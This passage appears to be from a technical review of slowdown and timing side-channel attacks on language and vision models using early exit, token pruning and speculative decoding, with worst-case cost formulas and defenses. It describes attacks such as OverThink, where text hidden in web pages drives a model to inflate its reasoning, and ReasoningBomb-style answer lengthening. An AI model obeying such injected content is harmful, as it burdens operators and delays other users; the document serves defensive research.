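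Nobody appears to have published such a test on a text-generating decoder model with early exit in 2025 or 2026. The September survey lists none. An earlier survey, *Energy-Latency Attacks* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025), lists SAME as an attack on multi-exit transformers but includes no early-exit decoder. Recent work on decoding has turned to speculative methods. *Speedbumps* (2026) and *Adversarial Prompts for Acceptance Collapse in Speculative Decoding* (2026) study inputs that make the full model reject the drafted tokens.

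### The most an attack can restore

Even without such a test, we can calculate the worst case for early exit. If a share p of tokens exits after a fraction r of the layers, the average token uses 1 − p(1 − r) of a full pass. At worst, an attacker reduces p to zero. If each token goes through one exit check, which takes a fraction e of a full pass, the computation grows by a factor of

(1 + e) / (1 − p(1 − r) + e)

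With p = 0.9, r = 0.25 and a negligible e, the factor is about 3.1, the same as the ideal speedup, because the attack removes all the savings from early exit. If the check takes 5% of the computation in a full pass, the factor falls to 2.8, since ordinary tokens need the check too. The attacked model then does 5% more work than the full-depth model.

With many exits, the checks can become the larger problem. In GPT-2 XL, the output head takes more arithmetic than a layer. Using it after each of the first 47 layers would make a token that never exited take 2.3 times the arithmetic of the full-depth model. Exit rules that need less arithmetic therefore also reduce the damage an attacker can do.

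The same limit applies to threshold-based token pruning. If a model normally drops 90% of the prompt's tokens after a quarter of the layers, an attack that prevents all dropping raises the number of token-layer pairs by a factor of 3.1. The number of comparisons in attention rises more, by a factor of 3.9, because it depends on the square of the number of tokens.

The following table compares the largest possible increases for several designs, leaving out the work of checks and routers:

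| Design | Normal amount | Maximum | Largest increase |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Early exit, 90% of tokens after a quarter of the layers | 32.5% of a full pass | 100% | 3.1× |
| Early exit, 50% of tokens after a quarter of the layers | 62.5% of a full pass | 100% | 1.6× |
| FlexiDepth | 24 layers | 32 layers | 1.3× |
| LongCat-Flash | 27 billion weights | 31.3 billion weights | 1.2× |
| Token pruning with a fixed budget | Fixed | Fixed | None |
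| Any model, answer lengthened from 200 to 8,000 tokens | 200 tokens | 8,000 tokens | 40× |

Self-speculative decoding can become slower than ordinary decoding. If the later layers reject every draft, a round with eight drafts from the first quarter of the layers takes as long as three full passes and produces only one token. Generation would take three times as long as ordinary decoding, and about seven times as long as LayerSkip's calculated normal time at that setting. Gu and colleagues leave open whether an attacker can reliably make speculative decoding slower than ordinary decoding. An operator can limit the slowdown by turning drafting off when the share of accepted tokens drops.

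The ceiling applies to computation, but delays can grow by more. Hong and colleagues also tested a model split between a small device and the cloud, where images that exited early did not cross the network. The attack sent at least 96% of images to the cloud. Average delay rose from 0.5 to about 11 milliseconds on one set of images (about 22 times as long) and from 7.4 to about 11 milliseconds on the other (about 1.5 times as long). The paper's own figure of 1.5 to 5 times is much lower because, as Gu and colleagues point out, it compares the delay with the roughly 2 milliseconds the attacker spends on each image.

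### Inputs that lengthen the answer

An attacker who can make the answer longer has a higher ceiling, which depends on the output limit and the normal length of an answer. Gu and colleagues report that Engorgio, an attack on open models, made answers about 2 to 13 times as long and usually reached more than 90% of the allowed length. ReasoningBomb made reasoning models write about 19,000 tokens on average, six to seven times as many as for ordinary questions. Another attack, OverThink, hides text in web pages that a model reads while answering another user's question. It increased the number of reasoning tokens by a factor of up to 46, and the answers stayed correct.

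A high output limit lets attackers force a model to do more computation. NMTSloth, a paper that presents an attack of the same name, found that 1,370 of the 1,455 public translation models it checked allowed outputs of 500 to 600 tokens, far more than a typical translation needs.

The difference matters for how many malicious requests it takes to overload a service. Suppose the servers are 70% busy and an attacker's requests replace a share a of the ordinary ones. If each malicious request takes A times the normal work, the servers reach their limit when

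0.7 × (1 + a(A − 1)) = 1

With A = 3.1, about 21% of all requests would have to be malicious. If malicious requests instead produced answers 40 times as long, 1.1% would be enough, assuming work is proportional to the number of generated tokens. The two effects multiply, so a request that makes an early-exit model write 40 times as many tokens and run every one at full depth takes 123 times the normal work.

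### When does extra computation become a failure?

A large slowdown in one part of a system may hardly affect the whole. Gu and colleagues express this with a simple formula. If a stage normally takes a fraction f of the total time and an attack makes it A times as slow, the total time grows by a factor of

1 + f(A − 1)

If users or other programs can wait at most D and the normal time is T, the attack causes a missed deadline only when

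A > 1 + (D/T − 1) / f

Suppose early exit speeds up only decoding, decoding normally takes 70% of the total time, and the deadline is twice the normal total time. To cause a missed deadline, an attack must slow decoding by a factor of more than 2.4. In the worst case, it removes all early exits and slows decoding by a factor of 3.1, which is enough. If decoding normally takes only 40% of the total time, the attack must slow it by a factor of more than 3.5, so removing all early exits would not be enough.

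Measurements from other systems also show that the whole system slows less than the stage under attack. SlowTrack, an attack on the cameras of self-driving cars, slowed the stage that follows objects from frame to frame by a factor of 454 on average. The whole camera system slowed by a factor of 28, which was still enough to cause crashes in most of the simulated drives.

Sharing can also have the opposite effect, turning a modest increase in work into long delays for other users. The GateDrain attack targeted a small model on a device that passed uncertain images to a larger model in the cloud. The attack raised the share of images passed on from 46.3% to 99.9%, so the cloud received 2.16 times as much work. The cloud servers were already near capacity, and the slowest 1% of other users' requests took at least 10 times as long as before. With other arrival patterns, the increase ranged from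 2.3 to 12.8 times.

The outcome also depends on whether work accumulates after the attack stops and on what the system does with late results. If the system already has a time limit, the attack may cause missing or shortened answers instead of delays. An operator can't determine any of this from the number of extra FLOPs, so Gu and colleagues recommend reporting each stage's share of the total time, the deadline and the existing limits along with the slowdown.

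When a language model processes requests in batches, an attacker might also make other users' answers worse. GateSkip gives each batch a fixed amount of computation, so requests with high gate values could take computation away from the others. In systems where one confident token makes the whole batch exit, a very easy request could force hard ones to exit with it. These are inferences from how the rules work, since the published tests used ordinary requests.

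### Where to put a cap

A cap on computation is useful against attacks because it doesn't need to recognize them. Detectors do need to, and they have a poor record. In the ReasoningBomb paper's own tests, the attack evaded detectors at least 98% of the time. However, a cap also cuts off legitimate requests that need more computation.

Gu and colleagues distinguish caps on the work that enters a compute-heavy stage from caps on the results that leave it. An object detector, for example, first proposes thousands of boxes that might contain objects, then compares them to remove duplicates. A common setting limits the number of boxes that remain. Lowering it from 300 to 10 reduced the output under four attacks from 152–300 boxes to 6–8. But the software applies this limit after making all the comparisons, so it limits the work passed to the next stage without reducing the work of removing duplicates.

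A defense called TrackShield instead limits how many objects enter the matching stage that SlowTrack attacks. This limit alone reduced tracking time from 139.9 to 12.6 milliseconds per frame, but it did not protect earlier stages. In a version of the tracker that also compares objects' appearance, that comparison happens before the limit applies and took 10.85 of the 10.94 seconds spent on tracking under attack.

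A limit on output tokens caps both decoding work and output length, because each token requires one decoding step. It does not limit the work in prefill, where a threshold rule for pruning could still keep every token of the prompt. A fixed pruning budget limits how many tokens enter the later layers, though the layers before the pruning step still process all of them. Asking the model in the prompt to be brief does not guarantee a limit, since the model may ignore the request and an attacker may remove it.

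Limiting each stage separately doesn't guarantee a limit for the whole system, because an attacker can stay just below every cap and still use a large total amount of computation, particularly when an agent calls a model many times. An overall limit can reduce delays, but it can also lower accuracy. In a GateDrain attack using many fake accounts, a cap on all unverified traffic cut the delay for the slowest 1% of ordinary requests from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds. But the small model had to answer the 52.1% of legitimate requests from unverified users that the cap turned away, up from 2.8%, which lowered overall accuracy from 89.7% to 85.5%.

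### Training and filtering

Adversarial training, the standard defense against manipulated inputs, adds such inputs to the training data. Hong and colleagues found that it gave image classifiers only limited protection against slowdowns. Gu and colleagues report that it failed in WAFFLE, a study of three kinds of multi-exit language model.

Researchers retrained multi-exit BERT models on texts in which they had randomly swapped about 20% of the words or replaced them with synonyms. This lowered the average exit under attack from layer 11.5 to between 6.1 and 6.4, no later than the average for ordinary inputs before retraining. But accuracy on ordinary inputs dropped by 8 to 18 points, far more than most operators would accept in return for early exit.

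Cleaning the input worked better in WAFFLE's tests. One method used a conversational model to rewrite the text before the classifier read it, which removes the odd wording that delays the exits. But conversational models are usually much larger than BERT, so rewriting every input would take more computation than early exit saves. An operator could rewrite only suspicious inputs, though that would require a detector.

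For images, the DefQ method adds little overhead because it changes the compression that the camera already applies. It restored early exits for at least 85% of images attacked with DeepSloth. An attacker who knows about a filter can still design inputs that work after filtering. In the GateDrain tests, twelve simple ways of cleaning images all failed against such an attacker, and at least 99.8% of the images again went to the cloud. Tests against attackers who don't expect a filter are therefore little help in predicting how long it will keep working.

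### Running times that reveal text

Encryption hides the content of messages between a user and a chatbot, but not the timing of the packets. Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, tested how much someone watching the connection could learn from that timing. They ran open models with five methods, including speculative decoding, that produce several tokens at once when the text is easy to predict. After several turns of conversation, a classifier trained on the delays could tell whether the user was asking about medicine or programming with 89.5 to 99.8% accuracy, depending on the method.

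Commercial services also leaked information. OpenAI's April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo answered easy prompts twice as fast as hard ones, while the June 2023 version of GPT-4 took equally long for both. On the ChatGPT website, the observer identified the topic from the packet times and sizes of a single response, with 79% accuracy for GPT-4 and 82% for GPT-4o. The user's language was harder to identify, with just under 50% accuracy among ten languages, where guessing would give 10%.

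With speculative decoding on open models, an attacker who could also add text to a user's prompt could tell from the delay, in 97 to 99% of cases, whether a secret number in the prompt began with a given digit. This attack requires much more access, since most people who can watch a connection can't change the prompts.

The attacks also become outdated when a provider changes its system. After a month, a classifier trained on GPT-3.5's delays did no better than guessing, while those for Claude 3 models still worked. Carlini and Nasr told OpenAI about the attacks in January 2024 and Anthropic in April 2024.

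Later work on speculative decoding found the leak beyond the systems of 2024. Gu and colleagues report that an observer could identify which prompt a user had sent with more than 90% accuracy, and could also extract text from the stored data that some systems use for drafting. They tested production systems based on the serving software vLLM. The signal was the number of accepted draft tokens, which affects the size and grouping of packets as well as their timing.

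### What has been shown for early exit and pruning

Carlini and Nasr tested five methods, none of which was early exit, layer skipping or token pruning. They list Mixture-of-Depths as vulnerable because its computation depends on the text, but they did not test it. The direct evidence about early exit comes from classifiers and one small transformer.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Auditing Membership Leakages of Multi-Exit Networks*, measured response times of image and other classifiers with up to six exits. They used the times to identify which exit an input had taken, with almost 100% accuracy when each model had a GPU to itself. When four models shared each GPU, average accuracy ranged from 71% to nearly 100%.

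Knowing which exit an input took can help an attacker work out whether it was in the training data, because models tend to be more confident about examples they have seen. This matters if, for instance, the training data came from one hospital's patients. For one classifier, knowing the exit raised the accuracy of such guesses from 68.0% to 76.8%. However, Li and colleagues found that models trained with several exits generally revealed less about their training data than ordinary models. On one set of images, attacks that did not use timing were right 71% of the time for the ordinary model and 54% for the multi-exit model, compared with 50% for random guessing.

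*GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated a leak from a 24-layer transformer that could exit after layer 12. The attacker's program ran on the same processor core as the model. Some Intel processors switch off their matrix unit in stages when it is idle, and the next operation on it can then take up to 20,000 cycles instead of about 50. The program timed its own operations on the unit to detect whether the model had recently used it. It identified the exit correctly every time, and it determined with 81% accuracy whether a text had been in the training data.

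This model was small, with vectors of only 256 entries, and the attack required sharing a processor core, which is hard to arrange. The result shows that an exit decision in a transformer can leak, but not that someone on the internet could read the exits of a large language model. In a batch, other users' tokens also affect how long each step takes, which would blur the signal. Some serving methods might make it clearer. DREX, for example, pauses a request only when its token doesn't meet the exit rule, so the pauses could mark the harder tokens. No published experiment appears to have tested this.

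Direct evidence is even scarcer for token pruning. Under a threshold rule, the time to first token depends on how many tokens the model keeps, so it could reveal what kind of text the prompt contains. With a fixed budget, two prompts of equal length require the same computation, so this signal should largely disappear.

A model that always runs every layer can also leak information. Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024), in *Time Will Tell*, estimated the length of an answer from the total response time. By combining this estimate with the sizes of the encrypted messages, they identified the target language of a translation with 76 to 83% precision on three models. In a task where GPT-4o classified a text and explained its choice, the length of the answer revealed the class 74.7% of the time. These attacks work on any model that generates one token at a time, so they are not evidence about early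 exit. But hiding only how many layers each token uses would not prevent them.

### What it takes to hide the time

Adding random delays is the simplest idea, but repeated measurements average them out. If two exits differ by Δ milliseconds and the noise has a standard deviation of σ, the number of measurements needed to tell them apart with 95% confidence is about

N = 2 × (1.96 σ / Δ)²

With noise of 30 milliseconds, a difference of 3 milliseconds requires about 770 measurements, while a difference of 11 milliseconds requires only 58.

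Li and colleagues' method, TimeGuard, therefore computes the delay from the input and a secret key, so that sending the same input again always gives the same delay. With enough delay, knowing the timing no longer improved the guesses about training data, and answers still came faster on average than from the full-depth model. Holding every answer until the longest possible time has passed hides the exit completely but removes the speedup.

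For chatbots, Carlini and Nasr propose sending tokens at a constant rate. If no token is ready, the server sends an empty message, and if several are ready, it sends one and holds the rest. Shortening the interval between messages reduces the delay but adds empty messages. Zhang and colleagues' attack would still be possible if the server stopped sending messages at the end of the answer.

Grouping several tokens into one packet did not prevent the attack on its own. Claude 3 Opus sometimes grouped tokens this way, and the first attempt to distinguish two prompts was right only 60% of the time. But the packet sizes revealed how many tokens each packet contained, and correcting for this raised the accuracy to 100%. To work, grouping would also need packets of constant size. Making all requests in a batch wait for the slowest token would also hide which request needed more layers, but with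 large batches it removes most of the saving.

Constant-time execution, which does the same work for every input, is a common defense in cryptography, where the extra work is small. For early exit, it means running every layer, which takes 3.1 times the average computation in the example. In a mixture-of-experts model that uses 2 of 16 experts per token, Kalyanapu and colleagues estimate that running all 16 would take up to 8 times as long.

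| Remedy | Cost | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|
| One token every 10 ms | Almost no delay, 50 to 300% more data | Length of the answer |
| One token every 80 ms | 4 to 13 ms of delay per token, less than 10% more data | Length of the answer |
| Several tokens per packet | A wait until the packet is full | Number of tokens, unless all packets are the same size |
| Delay to the longest time | The whole gain in speed | Activity visible on the same processor |
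| TimeGuard | Part of the gain in speed | Some information about the exit |
| Every layer for every token | 3.1 times the average computation in the example | Length of the answer |

Delaying the answer doesn't help against an attacker on the same processor. In one test by Kalyanapu and colleagues, an image classifier took almost the same total time whether it exited early or not, and the attacker still identified which path it had taken 99.7% of the time. Keeping the matrix unit switched on closes this leak but raises power use by up to 12%. Keeping it in its slowest state uses no extra power but makes programs up to 35% slower. Lenovo released an update in June 2024 that removes the most serious versions of the leak on its servers.

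A fixed budget provides much of the benefit of constant-time execution with less computation. In the earlier pruning example, every 4,000-token prompt uses 44% of the full-depth model's token-layer pairs, and an attacker can't raise that share. A threshold rule would have to run all the pairs for every prompt to be equally uniform. Under a fixed budget, quality still suffers on prompts that need more tokens, and an attacker could try to get important tokens dropped.
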